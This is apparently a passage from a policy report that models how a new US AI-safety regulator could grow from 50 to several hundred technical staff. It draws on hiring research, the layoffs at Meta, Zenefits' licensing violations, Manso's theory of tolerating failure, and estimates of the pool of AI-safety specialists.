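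In March 2025 a court ordered CISA to take dismissed employees back. The agency put them on paid leave, so it was paying specialists it did not allow to work. An appeals court suspended the order in April.

Later changes have mostly increased the government's freedom to dismiss:

- Under an order of April 2025, a probationary employee loses her job at the end of probation unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her would serve the public interest.
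- A rule that OPM completed in February 2026 created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff who influence policy. Anyone the president moves into it can no longer appeal a dismissal to the MSPB. OPM expected about 50,000 posts to qualify, and a regulator's rule-writers could well be among them.

Even staff who keep the right to appeal need a board that can rule on their cases. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) had too few members to issue final decisions for much of 2025, until a new member joined in October, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

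Private employers have less freedom to dismiss staff in Britain than in the United States. Employers in Britain, including AI laboratories with London offices, need a fair reason to dismiss anyone with two years' service. That threshold falls to six months in January 2027. The difference between a laboratory's freedom to dismiss staff and a regulator's is therefore smaller in London than in San Francisco.

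### Whether managers choose better than tests

Supporters of hiring discretion assume that managers can see qualities in a candidate that a formal procedure misses. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) tested this at 15 companies with low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced an online test at different times in different places. It rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red, but managers could overrule it.

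After a location introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 15 percent longer. The researchers also looked at how often managers hired a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner, and the researchers found no sign that these people were more productive while they stayed. If the managers had good private information about applicants, their exceptions should have worked out at least as well as other hires.

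The result may not carry over to a regulator. The companies hired thousands of people for similar jobs, so the test's designers could learn which answers predicted success. No comparable record exists for people who evaluate frontier models, and an experienced engineer may judge candidates for that work better than any current test. The study is still a good reason to check whether managers' exceptions work out.

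Discretion is more dangerous when politicians have it. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) uses records of all public employees in Brazil from 1997 to 2014 to compare supporters of parties that narrowly won local elections with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. Because chance largely decides a very close election, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Supporting the winner raised a person's chance of having a public job by about ten percentage points, an increase of nearly half. Political connections also led to the selection of less competent people.

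Brazilian mayors had more jobs to give out than the head of a small US agency would, so the effect might be smaller at such an agency. The evidence on US merit rules is mixed. Aneja and Xu (2024) found that the reforms that began in 1883 reduced delivery errors at post offices. Moreira and Pérez (2024) studied customs offices and found that entrance exams brought in people with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but did not make revenue collection more cost-effective. The offices also hired more people into posts exempt from the exams. Managers at a regulator with a narrow exemption for technical experts might likewise describe ordinary jobs as technical.

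### Keeping merit rules without the delay

Merit rules protect a regulator's independence as well as the quality of its staff. If a minister or a White House aide can choose the inspectors, a laboratory with political allies may be able to influence who inspects it. Open competition also gives people outside the laboratories' networks a chance at the jobs, which helps the agency avoid hiring only from the companies it regulates.

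But many federal hiring procedures are poor tests of merit. The Federation of American Scientists reports that for 90 percent of competitive job announcements open to the public, agencies relied only on applicants' ratings of their own skills and a personnel specialist's review of their résumés. An applicant who claims to be an expert in everything can outrank an engineer who answers more honestly. Replacing this procedure with a test of applicants' skills could improve selection without giving managers unlimited discretion.

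In pilots that began in 2019, agencies had specialists in the field review résumés and interview candidates, and veterans who passed kept their hiring preference. A December 2024 law encourages wider use of such assessments. The UK AI Security Institute more than tripled its technical staff within a civil service that normally requires open competition, so merit rules and fast growth can coexist, at least on a small scale.

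An expert test can't prevent every kind of political selection. The 2025 hiring plan that promised faster recruitment also added an essay question asking applicants how they would advance the president's policies. OPM later said answers were optional. A statute could forbid such questions and let only technical staff decide who passes.

Expert assessment takes time from people who are already busy. If specialists had spent ten minutes on each of the 25,000 CTMS applications, they would have needed about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. Suppose instead that a regulator first used an automatically marked test to narrow 600 applicants for 30 testing posts to the best 100, who each then had two interviews with an expert. At an hour and a half per interview, including the notes, the interviews would take 300 hours. Ten experts could finish them in about a week, well within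 the 31 days that OPM's roadmap allows for rating and selecting candidates. At ten expert hours per hire, an agency making 110 of these appointments a year would use 1,100 hours, a little over half of one full-time job.

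## Tolerance for failure

A company can grow quickly partly because it can survive misjudging people and plans. Fast growth brings four kinds of failure: hiring the wrong person, hiring too many people, starting a project that comes to nothing, and breaching a duty in a way that harms outsiders. A regulator could survive some of these mistakes too, but the consequences would fall on different people than they do at a company.

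| Failure | Who pays in a company | Who pays in a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A bad hire | Shareholders, and colleagues who redo the work | Taxpayers or levy payers, colleagues, and any company the person treats wrongly |
| Too many hires | Dismissed staff and shareholders | Taxpayers or levy payers, perhaps for years |
| A failed project | Shareholders | Taxpayers or levy payers, and officials whose careers suffer |
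| A breach of duty | Customers and the public, then shareholders through fines and lost value | Regulated companies and the public, who can rarely claim compensation |

Shareholders bear much of the cost of a company's first three failures, but they chose to take that risk, whereas taxpayers didn't choose the risk of a regulator's failures and can't sell their stake. A breach of duty by either a company or a regulator hurts outsiders, but US law usually bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions, so a laboratory that lost sales because a regulator misjudged its model would probably recover nothing.

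### Meta's over-hiring

Meta grew from 44,942 employees at the end of 2019 to 86,482 at the end of 2022 (Meta, 2023). The later figure still included most of the 11,000 people the company had decided to lay off that November. Headcount growth averaged only 24% a year, so a company can over-hire badly without coming near hypergrowth.

Zuckerberg (2022) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* that he had wrongly expected the surge in online shopping at the start of the pandemic to last, and had invested accordingly. When revenue fell short, he cut 13 percent of Meta's staff and took the blame. In March 2023 he announced another 10,000 job cuts and dropped 5,000 vacancies, according to Axios' *Meta to cut 10,000 more jobs, eliminate 5,000 openings* (2023). The two rounds removed about 21,000 jobs, half as many as Meta had added in three years. Meta (2024) reported a headcount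 of 67,317 at the end of 2023, still 50 percent higher than in 2019.

Meta's severance and other personnel costs came to about $2.1 billion, or $102,000 for each job cut. Its total restructuring bill for 2022 and 2023 was $8.1 billion, more than half of it from giving up offices. A new agency that signed long leases for staff it had not yet hired would run the same risk. Meta's share price had also fallen from over $300 to around $100 in a year, according to DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff*, although weak advertising revenue probably explains more of that fall than over-hiring does.

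Meta's operating income fell from $46.8 billion in 2021 to $28.9 billion in 2022, then recovered to $46.8 billion the next year. WHYY's *Facebook parent Meta slashes 10,000 jobs in its ‘Year of Efficiency’* reports that Zuckerberg said many things had gone faster since the first job cuts, but he was defending a second round at the time.

The people who lost their jobs had less chance to recover, especially those whose visas depended on them. Meta offered its US staff 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, so someone with three years received 22 weeks' pay. A federal employee under 40 laid off after three years would normally get three weeks' pay. If a regulator over-hired and then had to shrink, its staff would bear more of the loss than Meta's did.

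A regulator that hired too many reviewers might not shrink at all, because its budget wouldn't fall the way Meta's revenue did. Congress might notice the surplus only if someone compared the number of reviews with the number of reviewers.

A recent project at Meta also failed. In May 2026 the company laid off about 8,000 people and moved another 7,000, many of them into new groups building AI tools, according to Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees*. In June Zuckerberg told staff that the company had made "mistakes" in this overhaul, according to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents, reports that by August the overhaul was unravelling because employees had rebelled and the technology had disappointed.

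Zuckerberg said Meta would "almost certainly make more" mistakes, as quoted in Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). He controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could say this without risking his job. An agency director who told a congressional committee the same thing about the agency would not have that protection.

### Zenefits

The closest private parallel to a fast-growing regulator is a company, such as Zenefits, whose staff needed official permission to do their jobs. Zenefits gave small businesses free personnel software and made its money as their insurance broker. It opened in January 2013 and had almost 1,500 employees by mid-2015. If it began with ten people, its headcount doubled about every four months.

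Anyone selling insurance needed a licence in each state where they sold it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) found that Zenefits' licensing controls "did not keep pace with its rapid growth". Offer letters usually required recruits to have a licence before their first day, but some started work without taking the exam. Others had passed it but spoke to customers in the weeks or months before their licence arrived. Zenefits was selling in all 50 states by early 2014, but for another year it required its sales staff to hold licences only in California or Arizona, where they were based.

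In California, the company's own review found that unlicensed employees had handled at least 1,994 (about a quarter) of the 8,118 policies it sold between January 2014 and November 2015, according to BenefitsPRO (2016).

The company also evaded the training rules. California required 52 hours of study before the licensing exam. Parker Conrad, the chief executive, wrote a program that kept an online course's timer running while the user was away, though users still had to pass the exam. About 100 employees received instructions for the program, and managers helped fix it when it broke. In the summer of 2014 Conrad told his head of sales that staff should stop using it, but neither man passed the message on, and many recruits continued to receive it until late 2015. As in ICE's surge, managers had put getting recruits to work ahead of meeting the training standard.

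At least 40 state regulators penalised Zenefits, for a total of more than $11 million. California imposed the largest penalty, $7 million, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance commissioner's enforcement action against Zenefits results in multi-million dollar penalty* (2016). Of this, $3 million was for the licensing breaches and $4 million was for evading the study hours, with half of each suspended. Fortune's *More Trouble For Zenefits Over Unlicensed Insurance Sales* (2017) reports that New York fined the company $1.2 million, citing poor compliance controls and training. Zenefits paid the SEC $450,000 and Conrad paid it about $534,000 for misleading investors. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

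Investors' reaction cost much more than the fines. The company's valuation fell from $4.5 billion to about $2 billion in a settlement that gave investors a larger share of the company, and Conrad's stake lost about $67 million in value. Neither the SEC nor California gave a figure for customers' losses, so it isn't clear how many received bad advice. Conrad resigned in February 2016 and announced a new software company 13 months later.

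Growth can't have caused the first shortcut, because Conrad shared his program in June 2013, when Zenefits was five months old. In the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *TDCI Levies $62,500 Fine Against Zenefits*, the state's insurance commissioner blamed the former leaders, under whom compliance was "almost an afterthought". California's commissioner blamed the culture those leaders had created. But growth probably spread the practice, because recruits learn what is normal from their managers, and most of the managers at Zenefits were new too.

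Zenefits' most useful repair was to change its sales software in June 2015 so that salespeople couldn't close a sale without the right licence. An AI regulator could similarly set up its case system, before it starts hiring in bulk, to block sign-offs by testers who lack the required clearance or training. A growth target that counts only hires gives managers a reason to put off such controls.

### Manso's model of experiment

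A regulator that worried only about becoming another Zenefits might never try a new way of testing a model. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how to pay someone who can either use a method that works fairly well or try one that might work better. The best scheme for encouraging them to try the new method tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also needs job security and quick feedback on results.

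An invented example shows why. A tester examines one model a year for two years, and each model has a hidden flaw. Her usual method finds the flaw half the time. A new method either finds it 80 percent of the time or never finds it, with equal probability, so her chance of success if she tries it in the first year is 40 percent. If it finds the flaw, she uses it again in the second year, with an 80 percent chance of success. If it doesn't, she goes back to her usual method. The table gives the number of successes she can expect to be paid for.

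| How the agency treats her | Usual method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for every success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Pays for every success, but dismisses her if she fails in the first year | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Pays only for success in the first year | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pays only for success in the second year | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The agency should want her to try the new method, because it finds slightly more flaws over two years and the agency learns whether to use it afterwards. The threat of dismissal makes the usual method safer for her, and a bonus for first-year results makes it safer still. Paying her only for second-year results makes the new method the better choice for her. She also needs feedback to know when to switch methods. If she learned her first-year result only after the second year had ended, she would find at most 0.90 flaws by trying the new method.

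Job security alone isn't enough in Manso's model, because someone who earns the same whatever happens has little reason to make an effort. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso 2011) tested this in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated business. Those who were rewarded for later success and not penalized for early failure explored more than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new strategy. The participants played for small sums over a short session, so the result is only suggestive evidence about careers.

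Civil servants on permanent contracts resemble the fixed-wage group. They have the job security that Manso recommends but little reward for an idea that succeeds three years later. A laboratory's equity provides that reward because it vests over several years. Deferred cash could provide some of the same reward in an agency if it depended on results as well as on staying.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

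The best field evidence comes from biomedical research. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity, supported scientists for renewable five-year terms and let them change direction. Its first review was fairly lenient, and anyone who didn't pass got reduced funding for about two more years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder in the United States, mostly gave shorter grants for specific projects. A scientist whose project failed would find it hard to renew her grant.

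*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. According to Slate, the investigators were appointed between 1993 and 1995. The researchers weighted the comparison group so that its record before those years resembled the investigators'.

After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. A funder that judged the two programmes by their failures would have preferred the comparison group's programme, even though it produced fewer of the most-cited papers.

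The study can't isolate the effect of tolerance. The institute didn't choose people at random and may have picked those whose promise didn't show in their publication records. It also gave them prestige and generous funding as well as patience. Still, the pattern of more successes and more flops is what Manso's theory predicts. The blog Nintil finds the effect so large that it is "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that a model built around a small elite would work on a larger scale.

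A paper that nobody cites wastes some money and time, but it doesn't hurt anyone outside the laboratory. The study is therefore a good guide for the part of a regulator that invents new tests, but a poor one for the part that decides whether a company may release a model. Public funders can also be patient. Since 2004, NIH's small Pioneer Awards programme has given unusually creative scientists five years of support without a detailed project plan.

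### Why agencies fear errors more than delay

The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained much of this caution in *Bureaucracy* (1989). Public managers generally can't keep the money they save, choose their own goals, or hire and buy as they think best, because legislators, courts and other outsiders control these things. Progress towards a goal such as "safety" is hard to measure, but it is easy to check whether a manager broke a hiring rule, so managers pay more attention to their constraints than to their goals. A manager who skips a step to fill a post three months early gains very little if the recruit is good, but takes the blame if the recruit is bad.

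An agency's overseers all find errors easier to deal with than delay. Auditors compare what officials did with written rules, so they can spot a missing document more easily than work nobody started. The Commerce Department's inspector general criticised the CHIPS offices for lacking a full workforce plan even though they had beaten their hiring goal. Courts can strike down a decision, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce a rule. Lawsuits over slow decisions are hard to win.

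Legislators and journalists need a story with a victim. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, complained that Congress had held many hearings on drugs his agency had approved, but he couldn't find a single hearing on its failure to approve a drug. People harmed by a bad drug can testify, but those who would have benefited from a delayed one usually don't know it.

For an AI regulator, delay could be as dangerous as a wrong decision. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, a company could release its model if the government missed the review deadline. If that model then helped someone carry out a cyberattack, Congress would ask why nobody had finished the review. Lawmakers could expose delays earlier by requiring the regulator to publish how many review deadlines it missed and how many testing posts were empty at the time.

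### The case for caution

Much of this caution is justified when an agency can force people to do things. A business that disliked Zenefits could use another broker, but a laboratory can't choose another regulator. An untrained inspector could leak the laboratory's model, or wrongly block a release, and the laboratory would have to comply until a court reversed the decision. A wrong decision can also become a precedent for later cases. This is why the law makes agencies give reasons, hear the other side and keep records, all of which take time. Wrongly approving a dangerous model matters at least as much, since the public never agreed to the risk.

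This is a strong argument for careful decisions but a weaker one for slow hiring, because a regulator with too few experts will also make bad decisions. The agency can take more chances on recruits if they begin with little power. A new tester could run experiments from her first week, for example, but until she finished her training, an experienced colleague would co-sign any finding that might lead to a penalty. A bad hire would then waste some salary and supervision, but would be less likely to harm companies.

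### What the law could allow

A statute could protect experiments by separating them from enforcement. The regulator could run a new test alongside the established one and base its decision only on the established one until outside experts had validated the new one. If the new test suggested a serious danger, it would trigger a full review but no penalty. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA has since 1976 collected confidential reports of safety errors for the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally doesn't use them to punish the pilots who send them. Running both tests would take more staff time and computing power for each model.

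Pilot programmes with end dates would limit the harm from a bad idea. The US Office of Personnel Management can already waive many personnel rules for a "demonstration project" covering up to 5,000 people for five years. The first began at two Navy laboratories in 1980 and tested broad pay bands in place of grades. Congress later extended it indefinitely, so an end date doesn't guarantee that a programme will end. A regulator should publish in advance what result would justify continuing a pilot, because by the fifth year the people who run it will have a stake in defending it.

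The law could also set an acceptable error rate, as California did for Zenefits. Under the California Department of Insurance's *Stipulation and Waiver* (2016), the state would waive the suspended licensing penalty if later violations amounted to less than 1 percent of the policies issued over two years. This allowance did not cover further evasion of the required study hours. Congress also tolerates some error in federal programmes. An agency generally meets the rules on improper payments only if each programme's error rate is below 10 percent.

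A similar allowance for hiring would let managers move faster without treating each mistake as a scandal. Suppose a quicker procedure saves 30 days per hire but raises the share of bad hires from 5 to 10 percent. With 110 hires, the agency gains about nine person-years of work and makes five or six more bad hires. If it removes each of them after six months and takes three more months to find a replacement, it loses about four person-years, for a net gain of about five. If removal takes 18 months, the loss is nearly ten person-years, which is more than the agency gained. Tolerance for hiring errors therefore depends on managers using the probationary period to remove bad hires early.

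An agreed error rate has two weaknesses. An agency that makes 110 hires a year with a true error rate of 5 percent will exceed 5 percent in nearly half of all years by chance, so overseers should judge it over several years. Managers could also stay under the limit by keeping people they ought to dismiss. Having an outside panel review a sample of recruits would be safer than counting dismissals. The allowance should also exclude skipped security checks and falsified training, as California's excluded evasion of the study hours.

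Fixed-term posts are the best protection against hiring too many people. If a third of a 300-person agency is on two-year contracts with staggered end dates, the agency can shrink by up to 100 people within two years without a layoff. But in Manso's model, a researcher won't risk a new method if she has to leave before it produces results, and two years may be too short to invent a test, prove that it works and see others adopt it. A regulator could use two-year contracts for reviewers, whose workload may fall, and four- or five-year contracts for the people who develop its tests.

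## Setting a growth target for a new regulator

Suppose an AI regulator has 50 technical staff and wants 400 within 24 months. It would have to double every eight months, which is an annual growth factor of about 2.8, slightly higher than Anthropic's recent 2.7. It would also end up with several times the technical staff of UK AISI, which has a little over 100.

The calculation assumes that people start arriving immediately. If the first recruits arrive only after nine months, the regulator has 15 months left for three doublings, so it must double every five months, or grow by a factor of 5.3 a year.

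A new regulator is likely to grow slowly at first. The US Tech Force, the government's fellowship programme for technologists, launched in December 2025. It had ten people at work in May, about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). It eventually brought in nearly 90 people a month, but it was hiring early-career engineers for agencies across the government.

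### A month-by-month model

Two equations describe the plan:

staff next month = staff this month − leavers + arrivals

arrivals = offers made earlier × acceptance rate

The acceptance rate here is the share of offers that end with someone starting work, so a candidate who says yes and later withdraws counts as a refusal. Each enabler changes one part of the model:

| Input | Enabler | Value | Status |
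|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a month | Pay, and tolerance for failure | 12 on ordinary pay, 18 on better pay | Assumption |
| Acceptance rate with slow hiring | Pay | 43% on ordinary pay, 58% on better pay | Established (Mexican pay experiment) |
| Acceptance rate with fast hiring | Pay and hiring freedom | 52% on ordinary pay, 70% on better pay | Assumption: a fifth higher than with slow hiring, because fewer candidates withdraw while they wait |
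| Months before anyone starts, slow hiring | Hiring freedom | 9 | Assumption |
| Months before anyone starts, fast hiring | Hiring freedom | 5 | Reported (Tech Force) |
| Annual attrition without retention bonuses | Substitutes for equity | 15% | Established (SEC specialists in 2000) |
| Annual attrition with retention bonuses | Substitutes for equity | 10% | Assumption |
| Yearly cost per person | Budget | $300,000 on ordinary pay, $400,000 on better pay, $425,000 with bonuses | Assumption |

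Twelve offers a month at 43 percent acceptance would yield about five hires. The British institute gained roughly four to six technical staff a month as it grew from 30 to 100, so five a month is a reasonable assumption, and perhaps a generous one, for an agency offering ordinary pay. Doubling arrivals through better pay would take a raise of about 40 percent, by the Mexican experiment's estimate, which would bring the salary of someone at the US pay ceiling to nearly $280,000.

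The nine-month delay allows three months to write job descriptions and get posts approved, and six for hiring and security clearances. Federal hiring does not seem to be speeding up by itself. It took an average of 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than two years earlier, according to FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. Even GAO, which audits other agencies, took about 103 days to fill its most important posts in fiscal 2024.

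On ordinary terms, the regulator would shrink before it grew. Six of the original 50 staff would leave in the first nine months, and nobody would replace them. In the tenth month, about five people would join and perhaps one would leave, bringing the staff back to 49.

### Four packages compared

| Package | Arrivals a month | Staff after 12 months | Staff after 24 months | Annual growth factor | Yearly cost at final size |
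|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil-service terms | 5.2 | 58 | 107 | 1.5 | $32 million |
| Better pay only | 10.4 | 73 | 179 | 1.9 | $72 million |
| Faster hiring only | 6.2 | 84 | 141 | 1.7 | $42 million |
| Better pay, faster hiring and retention bonuses | 12.6 | 131 | 262 | 2.3 | $111 million |

None of the packages reaches 400. With the full package, the regulator would grow about as fast as OpenAI did, and with ordinary terms it would grow at roughly the CFPB's rate. These similarities mildly support the model, though several inputs are guesses and other reasonable guesses would give different totals.

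Over 24 months, better pay adds more staff than any other single change in the table. It adds 72 people to the total on ordinary terms, while faster hiring adds about 35. Together they add 142, more than the sum of the two, because a shorter hiring delay gives the regulator more months to benefit from better pay. Retention bonuses account for only 13 of the 262 staff in the full package.

The order depends on how long the regulator has. For the first 14 months, faster hiring produces the larger agency, because better pay has little effect until people start arriving. A regulator that must be useful within a year should therefore fix its hiring procedure first. The order also depends on how strongly candidates respond to pay. If better pay brought in only 10% more offers rather than 50%, perhaps because laboratories raised their salaries too, it would do no better than faster hiring over the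 full 24 months.

Higher pay may not bring staff in quickly if an agency keeps much of its old hiring process. The Tech Force offered $150,000 to $200,000, well above the usual pay for early-career government staff. By May 2026 it had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten had started, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Personnel offices were unsure which rules applied and had little practice in hiring from a central list. A faster hiring process isn't enough either. NIST has advertised testing posts at the US centre, CAISI, under direct-hire authority, and cites a severe shortage of candidates.

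### What it would take to reach 400

To reach 400 with the full package, the regulator would need about 20 arrivals a month, so it would have to make 29 offers a month instead of 18. On ordinary terms, it would have to make 62 offers a month instead of 12.

A regulator that tolerates more hiring mistakes could make some of the extra offers by using a shorter hiring procedure. UK AISI gives candidates for technical roles one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. If each takes an hour and a half of expert time, that is between 4.5 and 9 hours per candidate. If one candidate in four gets an offer, making 29 offers a month would take between 520 and 1,040 expert hours. For a team of 50, that is about 10 hours per person each month with the shortest procedure and 21 with the longest.

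If interview time limits the number of offers, the shorter procedure could double them. Under ordinary terms this would raise the final headcount from 107 to 177, almost as much as better pay would. But if the regulator has already interviewed every good candidate it can find, a shorter procedure only lets in weaker ones. The number of bad hires would also rise. If 5 percent of recruits are bad hires after the longer procedure and 10 percent after the shorter one, the full package would produce about 12 bad hires and the plan for 400 would produce 39.

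The budget could stop the plan before any of this mattered. CAISSI's $10 million wouldn't cover the 50 people the plan starts with. Representative Jay Obernolte's figure of $100 million a year would cover 235 people on the full package's terms, and the regulator would reach that size in month 22. A staff of 400 would cost about $170 million a year, not counting lawyers, managers or computing power. Obernolte's attempt to put the $100 million in his bill had some bipartisan support. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it.

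### Whether enough specialists exist

To reach 400, the regulator would have to hire about 390 people, including replacements for staff who leave. That is about 20 a month once recruits begin to arrive. The AI Talent Surge, the previous administration's campaign to hire AI specialists across the whole federal government, brought in around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The regulator would have to match that rate on its own for 19 months.

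*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the best available estimate of the specialist pool, at about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. It estimated staff numbers at 70 organisations from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and found that the total was growing by 21 percent a year. A reader pointed out that later editions had repeatedly raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher.

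The 390 hires would equal 65 percent of the 2025 estimate, or between a third and 43 percent if the reader is right. At 21 percent growth a year, the field would go from about 730 people at the end of 2026 to 1,060 at the end of 2028. The regulator would need to hire more people than the whole field would be likely to add in those two years.

Not all of the safety researchers counted in the estimate can test a model for a regulator. Many live outside the United States or could not get a clearance. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a similar problem in Britain, where the clearance process can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions.

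Many of the people who have tested frontier models work for the companies that make them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Developers had run 68 percent of these evaluations themselves. Even so, they may have few safety staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

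A regulator that hired much of this pool would also weaken the private evaluators it might want to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a mature system needs many different auditors, so that it doesn't depend on a few organisations that all work the same way. The paper notes that information security already has a better-established supply of outside testers.

The plan becomes more realistic if only some of the recruits are specialists. If 100 of the 390 were experienced evaluators and the rest were software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security testers, the regulator would need the equivalent of about one in seven of the people in the field at the end of 2026, which is still ambitious. There seems to be no good count of the engineers who could learn the work, but the United States has well over a million software developers. About 11,000 technologists had expressed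 interest in public service through the Tech Talent Project, which brings technologists into government, its director says in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

Experienced supervisors may be harder to find than recruits. AI safety research fellowships are expected to produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, but most will be junior, and employers already struggle to find senior people to supervise them.

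### Warning signs and when to slow down

A falling acceptance rate is usually the earliest sign of trouble. In the full package, 54 offers in a quarter should produce about 38 recruits. If only 27 start, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, and managers should check when candidates dropped out. Those who refuse at once may object to the pay or the job, while those who accept and then withdraw have probably waited too long. Jennifer Anastasoff, the Tech Talent Project's director, suggests asking whether the agency could hire an interested candidate within two months.

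Next, managers may start filling specialist posts with generalists. The Tech Force appointed its fellows at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the General Schedule, although a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the usual experience for that grade. This is harmless if the posts are for general software work. A regulator should count an evaluator's post as filled only when the recruit has passed an expert test for it, and report any other evaluator hires separately.

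The share of staff with under a year's service is more predictable. On the path to 400, it would reach 84 percent in month 17, when 43 experienced people would work with about 234 recruits. Under the full package, it would peak at 77 percent in the same month. The model may also overestimate how many recruits stay, because it applies the same attrition rate to everyone. Across the federal government, 33,802 people quit in fiscal 2023 with less than a year's service, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

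The most serious sign that a regulator is hiring too fast is a backlog that rises along with headcount. At the end of the first year, the plan for 400 staff would give the regulator about 185 people, 140 of them new. Suppose each recruit does a quarter of a full job at first and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The 185 people would then do the work of only 52, barely more than the 50 the agency began with. If the number of models to review had risen by more than a few percent, the backlog would be growing even though the staff had nearly quadrupled.

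Hiring won't clear every backlog. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers say companies now give them days instead of weeks with a new model. They often share a single connection to it, with a usage limit. A regulator with that problem needs earlier access to the models and more computing power. It should therefore record whether each late review was waiting for staff or for the company. The number of missed deadlines would be the obvious measure under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill.

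The regulator should halve its offers when recruits outnumber staff with a year's service by three to one, or when the backlog due to staffing has risen for two quarters in a row. The ratio is a judgement, and an agency with good training materials might manage four to one. The full package would go slightly above three to one for a month or two, while the plan for 400 would stay above it from month 12 to month 18. The count of recruits must include people who have accepted but not yet started, because they arrive months after their offers and the regulator would otherwise slow down too late. Stopping offers for a quarter would reduce the full package's 262 staff by only about 35.

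### How AI tools could change the target

The target of 400 assumes that each tester does about as much work as one does now. AI tools could reduce the number needed, but it is hard to know by how much, because they would speed up only part of the job. The table shows how many people could do the work of 400 on three invented assumptions:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | How much faster that part becomes | Staff needed |
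|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times | 350 |
| 50% | 4 times | 250 |
| 80% | 10 times | 112 |

Reading records of what a model did matters more now that models act as agents, carrying out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can make a huge mistake on the way to what looks like the right result, so evaluators must look at every step. An AI system can read thousands of these records in a day, far more than a person can, but staff would still have to check a sample of its results. If this checking took a tenth of the original work, the 250 in the table would become 290.

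AI could also reduce the time experts spend on hiring. The government has planned for AI agents to conduct standardised interviews with Tech Force applicants and summarise them for managers, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. This would help only if the interviews identified good evaluators, which a regulator could check by having experts interview some of the same applicants.

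The same tools also help the laboratories. If the laboratories released twice as many models that needed review, the regulator would need 500 people instead of the 250 in the table. There appear to be no published figures on how much AI speeds up a regulator's work, so the regulator should measure this itself by timing similar reviews with and without the tools.

Until it has those results, 250 technical staff is a better target than 400. Reaching 250 requires growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and the full package would get there in month 23. A team much smaller than 400 can also do useful work. Transformer reports that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. Congress could authorise 400 posts but release the last 150 only if, after a year, the regulator was still missing review deadlines because it lacked trained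 staff.
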